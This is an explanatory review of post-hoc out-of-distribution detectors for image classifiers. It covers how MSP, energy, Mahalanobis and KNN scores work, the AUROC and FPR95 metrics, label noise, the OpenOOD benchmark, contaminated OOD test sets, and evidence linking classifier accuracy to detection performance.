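# Post-hoc out-of-distribution detection on imperfect classifiers

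## How post-hoc detectors use a classifier, and how the classifier can be imperfect

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, so a network trained to name animals returns an animal for a photograph of a car, sometimes with great confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the field's name.

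An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data and belongs to one of the training classes. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of those classes. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird, ship and truck. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a standard benchmark for OOD detectors, gives apples and mountains as examples of OOD inputs for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Near-OOD images resemble the training data (other everyday objects, in this case), while far-OOD images, such as textures or handwritten digits, do not. A blurred photograph of a dog fits neither the ID nor the OOD definition well, because dog is a training class but the training photographs are not blurred. Zhang and colleagues count it as ID because of its class, but most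 studies leave such images out of the test.

A post-hoc detector computes an OOD score from a trained classifier without changing it. A higher score means the input is more like the training data, and the user rejects every input that scores below a chosen threshold. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) explains that these detectors are practical because they need no retraining, work with almost any architecture, and leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. But a detector can use only what the classifier learned in training, and that training may have gone badly.

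### From picture to score

Take a toy classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, and one photograph of a cat. The network's layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the features. In a ResNet-18, a small network common in this research, the last such list has 512 entries. Call it $f(x)$. The final layer then computes one number for each class $c$, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

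$$z_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$$

Suppose that the logits come out as 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This gives 94.7% for cat, 4.7% for dog and 0.6% for truck. The classifier predicts the class with the largest value, so it gets this picture right.

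Output-based detectors take their score from the logits or the probabilities. The oldest, and still the usual baseline, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which is simply the probability of the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c$$

The cat scores 0.947. The maximum logit, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, skips the softmax:

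$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_c z_c$$

Here the cat scores 6. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, pools all the logits by exponentiating them, adding them up and taking the logarithm of the sum:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Strictly, the energy is the negative of this quantity, so familiar images have low energy. The cat image scores 6.06, barely more than its largest logit, because the largest term makes up most of the sum.

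Now subtract 4 from every logit, leaving 2, −1 and −3. The probabilities do not move, since they depend only on the differences between logits, and MSP stays at 0.947. The maximum logit falls from 6 to 2 and the energy score from 6.06 to 2.06. Liu and colleagues express the point as an identity:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{MaxLogit}} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for familiar images, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar ones. In one example from their paper, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease, gives the same reason for trying energy. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects that the maximum logit ignores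 every class but the top one, and argues that a softmax score, whose denominator includes the other classes, generally separates familiar from unfamiliar images better.

Feature-based detectors stop a stage earlier, at $f(x)$, and measure how far it lies from the features of the training images. They need a set-up step, in which someone passes ID images through the finished network and stores the results in some form. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, store a mean feature vector $\mu_c$ for the training images labelled $c$, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describing how features scatter around their class means. The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that scatter:

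$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \left[-(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)\right]$$

A deviation counts more in a direction where the training features hardly vary. This formula is the core of the published method, which also perturbs the input slightly and combines several layers of the network.

K-nearest neighbours (KNN), in the version of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, does without class means. It scales every feature vector to length 1, $u(x) = f(x)/\lVert f(x) \rVert$, sorts the training images by their distance from the new one, and uses the distance to the $k$-th:

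$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert u(x) - u_{(k)} \rVert$$

Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes. They criticized the Mahalanobis method for assuming that features are normally distributed around each class mean, and a statistical test on their own network's features rejected that assumption.

| Detector | Computed from | Depends on the predicted class? | Training labels at set-up? |
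|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | Yes, it is that class's probability | No |
| Maximum logit | Logits | Yes, it is that class's logit | No |
| Energy | Logits | Only in that the largest logit dominates | No |
| Mahalanobis | Features | No, it uses the nearest class mean | Yes |
| KNN | Features | No | No |

Of the five detectors, only KNN uses neither the prediction in any form nor the labels at set-up. Other feature-based detectors can still depend on the prediction. Simplified Hopfield Energy (SHE), which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested, compares an input's features with the stored mean of the predicted class, so if the prediction is wrong, the features are compared with the wrong mean. All five detectors also depend on labels indirectly, because the network was trained on them.

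### Two measures on ten scores

Suppose a detector gives five ID images the scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, and five OOD images the scores 0.93, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Suppose also that the classifier assigns the ID image with score 0.55 to the wrong class, which makes it an ID error.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The five ID and five OOD images form 25 pairs. The top three ID images each score higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 15 pairs. The ID image at 0.90 scores higher than four OOD images, and the one at 0.55 scores higher than two. AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 84%, compared with 50% for a detector that guesses.

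FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID images, the threshold must accept all of them to reach 95%, so it drops to 0.55. Three of the five OOD images then pass, so FPR95 is 60%. With 9,000 ID images, 450 would fall below the threshold. The threshold depends only on ID data, so it can be set without knowing what the OOD inputs will be.

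Without the one misclassified image, the same detector has an AUROC of 95% and an FPR95 of 20%, even though its scores for the OOD images are unchanged.

FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently because FPR95 describes a single threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51% to 33%, but AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of textures, FPR95 improved from 59% to 53% and AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%.

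Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive. Zhang and colleagues use OOD images as the positive class, with higher scores meaning "more OOD". Reversing the classes doesn't change AUROC if the scores also change sign, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but it does change FPR95, which becomes the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. In the toy set, catching all five OOD images means rejecting every image that scores up to 0.93, including two ID images, so FPR95 is 40% instead of 60%. Readers can't convert one version of FPR95 into the other without the individual scores.

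### How a classifier goes wrong

A classifier that makes many mistakes may do so for quite different reasons, and they leave different marks on the logits and features.

The classifier's training labels may be wrong. Each step of standard training raises the logit of an image's label in proportion to how far that label's probability falls short of 1, and lowers the logits of the other classes in proportion to their probabilities. If an image of a cat is labeled "dog", training raises the dog logit for that image and shifts the features to do so.

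The classification task may be hard even with perfect labels. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training images each, and got test errors of 4.96% and 20.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that when many classes are similar, the classifier spreads probability over several of them, so a familiar image gets a low MSP score because its exact class is hard to determine. They proposed using the maximum logit instead. This raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% on a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, but by only 0.14 points in a CIFAR-10 setting. However, a good part of the 365-class average comes from artificial blobs and noise. On real scenes from classes outside the 365, AUROC rose from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 got slightly worse.

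Error rates this high also limit how many mistakes the threshold can reject. If the classifier mislabels 4.96% of ID images, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images could in principle reject every mistake and almost no correctly classified ID images. If it mislabels 20.7%, such a threshold has to accept at least three quarters of the mistakes, along with every OOD image that scores higher than the lowest-scoring mistake it accepts.

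The network may have too little capacity, meaning too few adjustable parameters to draw the boundaries the task needs. It then performs poorly on its training images as well as on new ones, and a network that stopped training too soon behaves in much the same way. Too much training can also be harmful. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note from earlier work that large networks tend to memorise wrong labels, especially late in training, which makes them less accurate on new images. They therefore kept two versions of every network: an early checkpoint, from the pass through the data with the best accuracy on correctly labelled validation images, and a last checkpoint, after a fixed number of passes (100 for a ResNet-18).

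Test accuracy does not distinguish these cases. Two classifiers may both misclassify 25% of test examples, one because it is too small and the other because it memorised incorrect labels, yet their logits or features may differ.

### Kinds of wrong labels

Label noise is the presence of wrong class labels in the training set, and the noise rate is their share. The rate leaves open where the wrong labels sit. Here is an invented training set with 1,000 images of each class and a noise rate of 20% in both halves of the table:

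| True class | Uniform: labelled cat | dog | truck | Class-conditional: labelled cat | dog | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 800 | 100 | 100 | 720 | 270 | 10 |
| Dog | 100 | 800 | 100 | 270 | 720 | 10 |
| Truck | 100 | 100 | 800 | 20 | 20 | 960 |

Uniform label noise makes every wrong label equally likely, so an image of a cat is as likely to be labeled "truck" as "dog". With class-conditional label noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class. For example, cats and dogs are often mislabeled as each other while trucks are rarely mislabeled, but which cat images get the wrong label is still random.

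Human label noise comes from real annotators, whose mistakes depend on the picture as well as the class. The cats labelled "dog" are likely to be the ones that look like dogs. For CIFAR-10N, a relabelled version of CIFAR-10, three people labelled each training image. The share of wrong labels is 9% with a majority vote, 17% with one annotator picked at random, and 40% with the worst of the three labels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues class these labels as real noise, together with those of Clothing1M, a set of product photographs from shopping websites. In the part of Clothing1M they used, 38% of the labels are wrong, but a program assigned those labels from keywords in the surrounding text.

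Comparing the kinds of label noise fairly requires keeping the noise rate fixed, and the supplement to *A noisy elephant in the room* describes how to do this. For uniform noise, the paper counts the wrong labels in the human set, picks that many images at random, and gives each one of the other classes with equal probability. For class-conditional noise, it reproduces the number of times annotators mistook each class for each other class. For example, if annotators labeled 270 cats "dog", then 270 randomly chosen cats are labeled "dog". This matches the human confusions between classes, but the errors no longer depend on what the individual image looks like.

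Mahalanobis shows most easily how the pattern of label errors can affect a detector. Suppose for simplicity that the features stay the same and only the statistics computed from them change. In the uniform half of the table, the "cat" mean is an average over 80% cats, 10% dogs and 10% trucks, and every pair of class means moves closer together, to 70% of the true distance. In the class-conditional half, the distance between the cat and dog means shrinks to about 45% of its true value, while the truck mean hardly moves. In both cases $\Sigma$ grows because each labelled class now includes images from other classes, and a larger $\Sigma$ reduces the measured distance of an OOD image.

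The label noise discussed so far is closed-set noise, where the correct label is on the list but the image has been given a different label from that list. A photograph of a horse labelled "dog" in the training set is a separate problem, because no label on the list is correct for it. Horses are still OOD by the definition above, even though the classifier has trained on one. If the training set contains at least $k$ such horses with similar features, a new horse will have $k$ close neighbours and KNN will score it as familiar. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues study only closed-set noise, so their results do not cover this case.

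### Where the faults could enter

A detector can inherit the classifier's faults through the parts of the classifier that its score uses. MSP, the maximum logit and energy are vulnerable at the final layer, because training fits that layer's weights to the labels even when the labels are wrong. Lee and colleagues called the softmax output a "label-overfitted" space and expected features to be safer. They acknowledged that flaws in the training data might affect their class means, but their detector passed an early check with random labels. KNN's score uses neither the final layer nor labels, so it can inherit faults only through the features $f(x)$.

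Sun and colleagues applied KNN to two ResNet-18 classifiers of CIFAR-10, one trained in the standard way and the other trained for longer with a method that pulls images of the same class together in feature space. Average FPR95 was 29% on the standard network and 11% on the other, although their accuracies were similar, at 94.2% and 95.1%.

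## Why benchmarks start from well-trained classifiers and curated data

Both of those networks were accurate and were trained on CIFAR-10's original labels. Researchers usually test detectors on classifiers like these. OpenOOD, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, is a useful example of this practice because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took all 20 of their detectors from it.

### The OpenOOD protocol

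The current version, 1.5, has four standard tests:

| ID dataset | Classifier | ID accuracy | Near-OOD images | Far-OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.06% | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.25% | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 86.37% | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
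| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 76.18% | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of those classes. Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD images for the CIFAR tests by content, so digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and scenes (Places365) all count as far-OOD. ImageNet's classes are too varied to sort OOD images this way, so the researchers called a dataset near-OOD if existing detectors did badly on it.

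For the first three tests, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 for 100 passes through the data, pick the best checkpoint using held-out validation images, and repeat the training three times. For ImageNet-1K, they download a trained ResNet-50 from torchvision, a public library of models. Every post-hoc detector runs on the same networks, so all 20 in the CIFAR-10 results are listed with the same classifier accuracy, 95.06%. Detectors with adjustable settings are tuned on OOD validation images kept separate from the test images.

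The detector varies while the classifier stays fixed, except that the ImageNet-1K test includes two vision transformers as well as a ResNet-50. Even within these limits, the ranking of detectors changes a lot. ASH, which sets the weaker activations in the network to zero before computing an energy score, had the best near-OOD AUROC of the 20 detectors on ImageNet-1K, at 78.2%. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 75.3%, against 88.0% for plain MSP. It also did much worse on the transformers than on the ResNet-50. If rankings depend this much on the dataset and the architecture, they could well depend on the classifier's faults too.

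A well-trained classifier still makes mistakes. The ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet images. But comparing the rows of the table can't isolate the effect of those mistakes, because the classes, the images and most of the OOD sets change along with the accuracy. Accuracy also varies among the OpenOOD methods that retrain the classifier (CSI reaches only 61.6% on CIFAR-100), but there the features change as well. Zhang and colleagues treat such drops in accuracy as a drawback for future work to monitor.

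OpenOOD has one setting in which the classifier is very inaccurate. For full-spectrum detection, Zhang and colleagues add corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes to the ID data. The ResNet-50 is unchanged, but its accuracy falls to 54.35%, and MSP's near-OOD AUROC falls from 76.0% to 60.8%. They attribute the drop in AUROC to the detectors' sensitivity to changes in image style. The classifier's extra mistakes may also contribute, but the images and the error rate changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

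### How error detection dropped out

The two-sided test of whether a score can distinguish ID images from OOD images goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who applied it to MSP. They also tested whether MSP could distinguish a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. They used the same classifiers for both tests, choosing standard architectures that perform well on each task.

| ID dataset | Test error | AUROC, correct vs wrong | AUROC, ID vs OOD | Mean MSP, wrong predictions | Mean MSP, OOD images |
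|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 91% | 86% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 96% | 80% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 90% | 66% | 63% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out that error detection got worse as the test error rose. They did not test how well wrong predictions can be separated from OOD images, but the averages in the last two columns are within six points of each other on all three datasets, which suggests that separating them might be difficult.

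It is also unclear which ID images they used in the OOD test. They say in one place that they used only the correctly classified test images, and in another that they used all test images. Their baseline figures fit the first description better. In the test against random noise, ID images made up 49% of the total for CIFAR-10 but only 43% for CIFAR-100, although both datasets have 10,000 test images. If the amount of noise was the same, some CIFAR-100 images are missing, probably the ones the classifier got wrong. In that case, the 90% in the table was measured with most of the difficult ID images left out.

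Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, addressed only OOD detection. They introduced ODIN, a detector that refines MSP, and presented the MSP baseline as a way to find OOD examples without retraining. They explained that the baseline works because "a well-trained neural network" tends to give ID examples higher softmax scores than OOD examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel had instead said that correctly classified examples score higher than both misclassified and OOD examples. The change in wording means that misclassified ID examples are expected to score high instead of low.

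Zhang and colleagues say that an ideal classifier with a detector should recognise whether an image belongs to a training class and, if it does, classify it accurately. They assign only the first task to OOD detection. Other researchers dispute whether a detector should be penalised for rejecting an ID image that the classifier mislabels.

Hendrycks and Gimpel asked later researchers to report the classifier's accuracy and to try a variety of datasets and architectures, and called it "needless" to tie evaluations to the exact ones in their paper. OpenOOD reports accuracy, but trains only one architecture for each of its three smaller tests.

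### Reasons, stated and inferred

The best documented reason is comparability. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evaluation settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD datasets. When every detector runs on the same network, differences in their scores can't come from differences in training. This explains why researchers use one classifier for all detectors, but not why they choose a well-trained one. A classifier trained on 40% wrong labels would make the comparison just as fair.

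The use of public checkpoints better explains why the fixed classifier is a good one. Zhang and colleagues say they left ImageNet's training set unmodified so that anyone could test existing pre-trained models directly, and created ImageNet-200 to keep the amount of computation manageable. Most models in public libraries were presumably trained to be accurate. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) tested detectors on 26 ImageNet classifiers from another public library. The classifiers covered many architectures and several kinds of pre-training, but their accuracies ranged only from 77.7% to 87.2%.

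The need for clean reference labels is a practical obstacle to studying the effects of wrong training labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, explain that researchers can either add artificial errors to a clean dataset, which don't follow the pattern of real mistakes, or use a naturally noisy dataset and measure accuracy against noisy test labels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues avoided this problem by using only datasets with both a noisy and a clean label for each image, which left them with 37,497 of the more than one million images in Clothing1M.

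The claim that a shortage of clean labels kept OOD researchers away from noisy classifiers is also an inference, since none of these papers makes it. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because computing AUROC requires knowing whether a test image belongs to any training class, but not which one. Researchers do need clean labels to measure the noise rate and to tell the classifier's mistakes from its correct predictions.

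The last reason is the appeal of a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged. Liang and colleagues argued that the obvious alternative, training on both ID and OOD images, might require "exceedingly large" networks to keep classification accurate. Post-hoc methods avoid this by working with a classifier that is already trained. One can infer that researchers then see the classifier's quality as someone else's responsibility, though none of those cited here says so. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues observe that benchmark designers choose OOD datasets with great care, while the ID training set is "seldom discussed".

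### Cleaning the OOD images

Zhang and colleagues curated the data for their CIFAR tests carefully. They removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the ID classes. They also excluded two older OOD datasets whose images had obvious processing artefacts, which made them too easy to detect.

Bitterwolf and colleagues did the same kind of work for ImageNet by eye. They drew 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets and looked for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, leaving unclear cases out of the count. Seven of their results are:

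| OOD test set | Images that show an ID object | In OpenOOD's ImageNet tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | No |
| Species | 57.0% | No |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | Yes, near-OOD |
| Textures | 25.6% | Yes, far-OOD |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | No |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | Yes, far-OOD |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | Yes, far-OOD |

Some of these images come from a category that is an ImageNet class under another name, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others happen to contain an ID object. For instance, the "striped" category of Textures often shows zebra stripes, and zebras are an ImageNet class.

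Such images penalise good classifiers. In one example, a photograph of a flying fox (a large bat, and truly OOD) had oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so MSP accepted the image, which the evaluation counted as a failure. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the image as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough for MSP to reject the image, which counted as a success.

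After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images containing ID objects, FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases. The Mahalanobis detector improved more than MSP, by 33.2% versus 25.6% on Species and 26.3% versus 19.6% on Places. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the acceptances counted as errors were images that contained an ID object.

A little arithmetic shows how low the ceiling can be. Suppose that a perfect detector scores every image with an ID object like an ordinary ID image, and every true OOD image below all of them. On SSB-hard, with 41.6% contamination, its FPR95 would still be about 40% and its AUROC only about 79%. OpenOOD's near-OOD result for ImageNet is the average of SSB-hard and NINCO, so half of it comes from this dataset. (OpenOOD lists 980 SSB-hard categories, where Bitterwolf and colleagues describe 1,000, so the contamination may differ slightly.)

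NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", is their replacement. It has 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes. The three researchers inspected every image, with a classifier's top five predictions on screen to help them remember the thousand ID classes. They then compared rankings on NINCO with those on the older datasets. For one pre-trained vision transformer, the best detector changed from ViM, which combines energy with a feature-based term, to Mahalanobis. A variant called relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth to second. With MSP as the detector, the best classifier also changed, from transformers with CLIP pre-training (on images and their captions) to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network.

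Contamination may not explain all of these changes, because NINCO's OOD classes also differ from those in the older sets. Comparing results on Species and Places before and after cleaning gives better evidence that cleaning alone matters, because the remaining images are the same.

### Wrong labels in the ID datasets

The ID datasets have errors too. Northcutt and colleagues looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They trained classifiers to flag images whose label disagreed with the prediction, then showed each flagged image to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

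By this measure, 0.15% of test labels are wrong in MNIST, 0.54% in CIFAR-10, 5.85% in CIFAR-100 and 5.83% in ImageNet. ImageNet's test labels are not public, so its figure is for the validation set, which OpenOOD also uses for testing. These figures are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged images. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they judged 16% of the labels wrong. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimate that the total for ImageNet is closer to 20%.

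That 20% is not comparable with the 40% noise rate of the worst CIFAR-10N labels. More than half of the errors the experts found among unflagged images were in pictures showing two ImageNet classes, where the given label was incomplete but not false. Only 3.2% of unflagged images had a single, clearly better label.

A wrong label in the test set changes accuracy and the number of ID errors, but not AUROC, as long as the image belongs to some ID class. The predictions of OpenOOD's ResNet-50 disagree with the labels on 23.8% of ImageNet test images. Up to a quarter of these disagreements could be label errors, if the network was right every time the label was wrong. On CIFAR-10, the same assumption gives a maximum of about a ninth.

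Accuracy on the original labels can even rank a worse network higher. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet classifiers on only the images for which the workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the annotators' systematic mistakes, but did not test this against other explanations. On the full test set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged.

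These figures are all for test labels, whereas a classifier learns from training labels. They still suggest that labels described as "clean" may contain errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the original labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as having 0% noise, which is nearly true for CIFAR-10. But if CIFAR-100's training labels resemble its test labels, about 6% of the labels used to train the "clean" classifier are wrong, and comparisons with it slightly understate the damage from label noise.

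### Earlier experiments with wrong labels

Before 2024, a few researchers had trained classifiers on wrong labels and looked at more than accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested their own Mahalanobis detector with random labels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues name two other studies, both from 2022, as perhaps the closest to theirs.

Pan, Yuan and colleagues added uniform label noise to the training data and measured the uncertainty estimates of two methods, MC dropout and deep ensembles. MC dropout switches off random parts of a network at test time and compares the resulting predictions. A deep ensemble compares the predictions of several separately trained networks. According to Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, OOD detection got significantly worse as the noise rate rose. But both methods need several predictions for each image, so the result does not directly cover a post-hoc detector that uses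 one ordinary classifier. The noise was also uniform, so the result does not cover the mistakes of real annotators.

Olmin and Lindsten studied calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. According to the same account, they found that stopping training early helps accuracy when labels are wrong but does not guarantee reliable confidence. This matters for MSP, which uses that confidence as its score. But calibration only concerns ID images, so a perfectly calibrated classifier could still be confident about a photograph of a kind of object that was not in its training data.

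## Whether a more accurate classifier detects unfamiliar images better

Training a poor classifier properly usually improves both its accuracy and its OOD detection. But the most elaborate modern training recipes often raise a good classifier's accuracy by a few points while lowering its AUROC for OOD detection by up to 15 points, averaged over many detectors. The evidence comes from three large comparisons of classifiers trained on standard, curated labels.

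The three papers report most of their results as correlations. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's uses only rankings, so it equals 1 when, for any two classifiers, the more accurate one is also the better detector. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither measures the size of the effect, so a correlation of 1 is compatible with an AUROC gain of 20 points or of 0.2.

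### Improving nothing but the classifier

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, studied a task closely related to OOD detection. In open-set recognition, researchers train a classifier on some of a dataset's classes and use the rest as unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, for example, the classifier learns six classes, and the other four are OOD.

The first experiments used a small network of nine convolutional layers on the field's standard benchmarks. They compared MSP on an ordinary classifier with two versions of ARPL, a training method that learns points in feature space representing "not this class". Pearson's correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, but this figure pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unfamiliar digits, while everyday objects are hard in both respects. The correlation could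 therefore be high even if accuracy made no difference within any one dataset.

A second experiment avoids the problem. On TinyImageNet, with 20 training classes and 180 unfamiliar ones, Vaze and colleagues kept the network design, the data and the detector (the maximum logit) the same and improved only the training, one change at a time:

| Training, each row adding to the last | ID accuracy | AUROC |
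|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data, random cropping | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, with training steps that shrink gradually | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random changes to the images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Small training steps at the start | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

AUROC rose at every step, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.93, but the gains were far from proportional. The second row added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC, whereas label smoothing added only 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.6 of AUROC. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the labelled class below 100% and divides the remainder among the other classes. If accuracy alone drove detection, label smoothing should have raised AUROC much less, so some changes to training must also affect the scores in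 other ways.

Across six benchmarks, the improved classifier with the maximum logit beat the published MSP baseline by an average of 15.6 AUROC points. Better training, with MSP still as the detection score, accounts for 13.9 of those points, and switching to the maximum logit accounts for the other 1.7. On the CIFAR-10 test, AUROC rose from 67.7% to 93.6%. Part of the improvement is due to a weak baseline, since its networks were trained for only 30 epochs. Training for 100 epochs raised MSP's AUROC on TinyImageNet from 57.7% to 68.9%.

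Vaze and colleagues then gave the stronger version of ARPL the same improved training. Its average AUROC was within 0.03 points of the plain classifier's. Much of the progress that earlier papers credited to special open-set methods may therefore have come from better training, especially as many of those papers didn't report the classifier's accuracy.

For ImageNet, they compared networks from several families, including VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet. They took two OOD sets of 1,000 classes each from the larger ImageNet-21K database, one close in meaning to the training classes (the SSB-hard set that OpenOOD uses) and one distant. Pearson's correlation between accuracy and OOD detection performance was 0.88 on the close set and 0.63 on the distant one. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in depth, it was 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. Four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and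 tested against CIFAR-10 gave 0.97, though four networks are too few to establish much.

### Two explanations for the link

A more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer ID images, so a detector has fewer of these errors to confuse with OOD images. Vaze and colleagues gave two other reasons why accuracy should help.

Calibration is one reason to expect a more accurate classifier to detect unfamiliar images better. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest when the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. A classifier that does better on test images is presumably closer to that ideal, so its low confidence should be a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar image. However, calibration concerns only ID images.

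The other reason is the length of the feature vector $f(x)$. Leaving out the constant, the logit for class $c$ is $w_c^\top f(x)$. When the network classifies an image correctly, a longer $f(x)$ raises the right logit and lowers the loss, so training lengthens it. If the image is hard to classify, a longer $f(x)$ also raises the wrong logits, and training tends to shorten it. Vaze and colleagues tracked the average length while training on six CIFAR-10 classes. Feature vectors for test images from all ten classes started at similar lengths, but those for the six familiar classes grew much more than the rest. A stronger classifier should therefore widen the difference in length between the two groups, and the maximum logit, unlike MSP, keeps most of that information. Even the length alone worked well as an OOD score.

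They noted in an appendix that the trend was less clear at very high accuracy. They could not tell whether this was because AUROC was nearing its maximum or because the relationship itself was weakening.

### 525 ImageNet classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, with MSP as the main detector. They took their OOD classes from ImageNet-21K and built a separate set of tests for each classifier:

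1. For every OOD class, they averaged the classifier's MSP over 150 images. A high average means that the classifier finds the class hard to reject.
2. They sorted the classes by this average and formed groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
3. They picked 11 groups, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10), and measured AUROC on 50 new images per class.

Level 5 is thus a test of median difficulty for each classifier, and two classifiers may face different classes there. At the hardest level, every classifier performed close to chance. Viceroy butterflies illustrate why, since they are not an ImageNet class but look almost exactly like monarchs, which are. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

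Spearman's correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. At difficulty levels 0 to 8 it was between 0.6 and 0.73, higher than for any other property examined, including parameter count and input image size. At the two hardest levels, accuracy was a much weaker predictor of AUROC.

Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and OOD detection fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. This drop doesn't prove that accuracy matters less for these classifiers, because restricting a comparison to classifiers of similar accuracy weakens the correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Within this group, the best predictor of OOD detection was how well MSP separated correct predictions from ID errors, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77.

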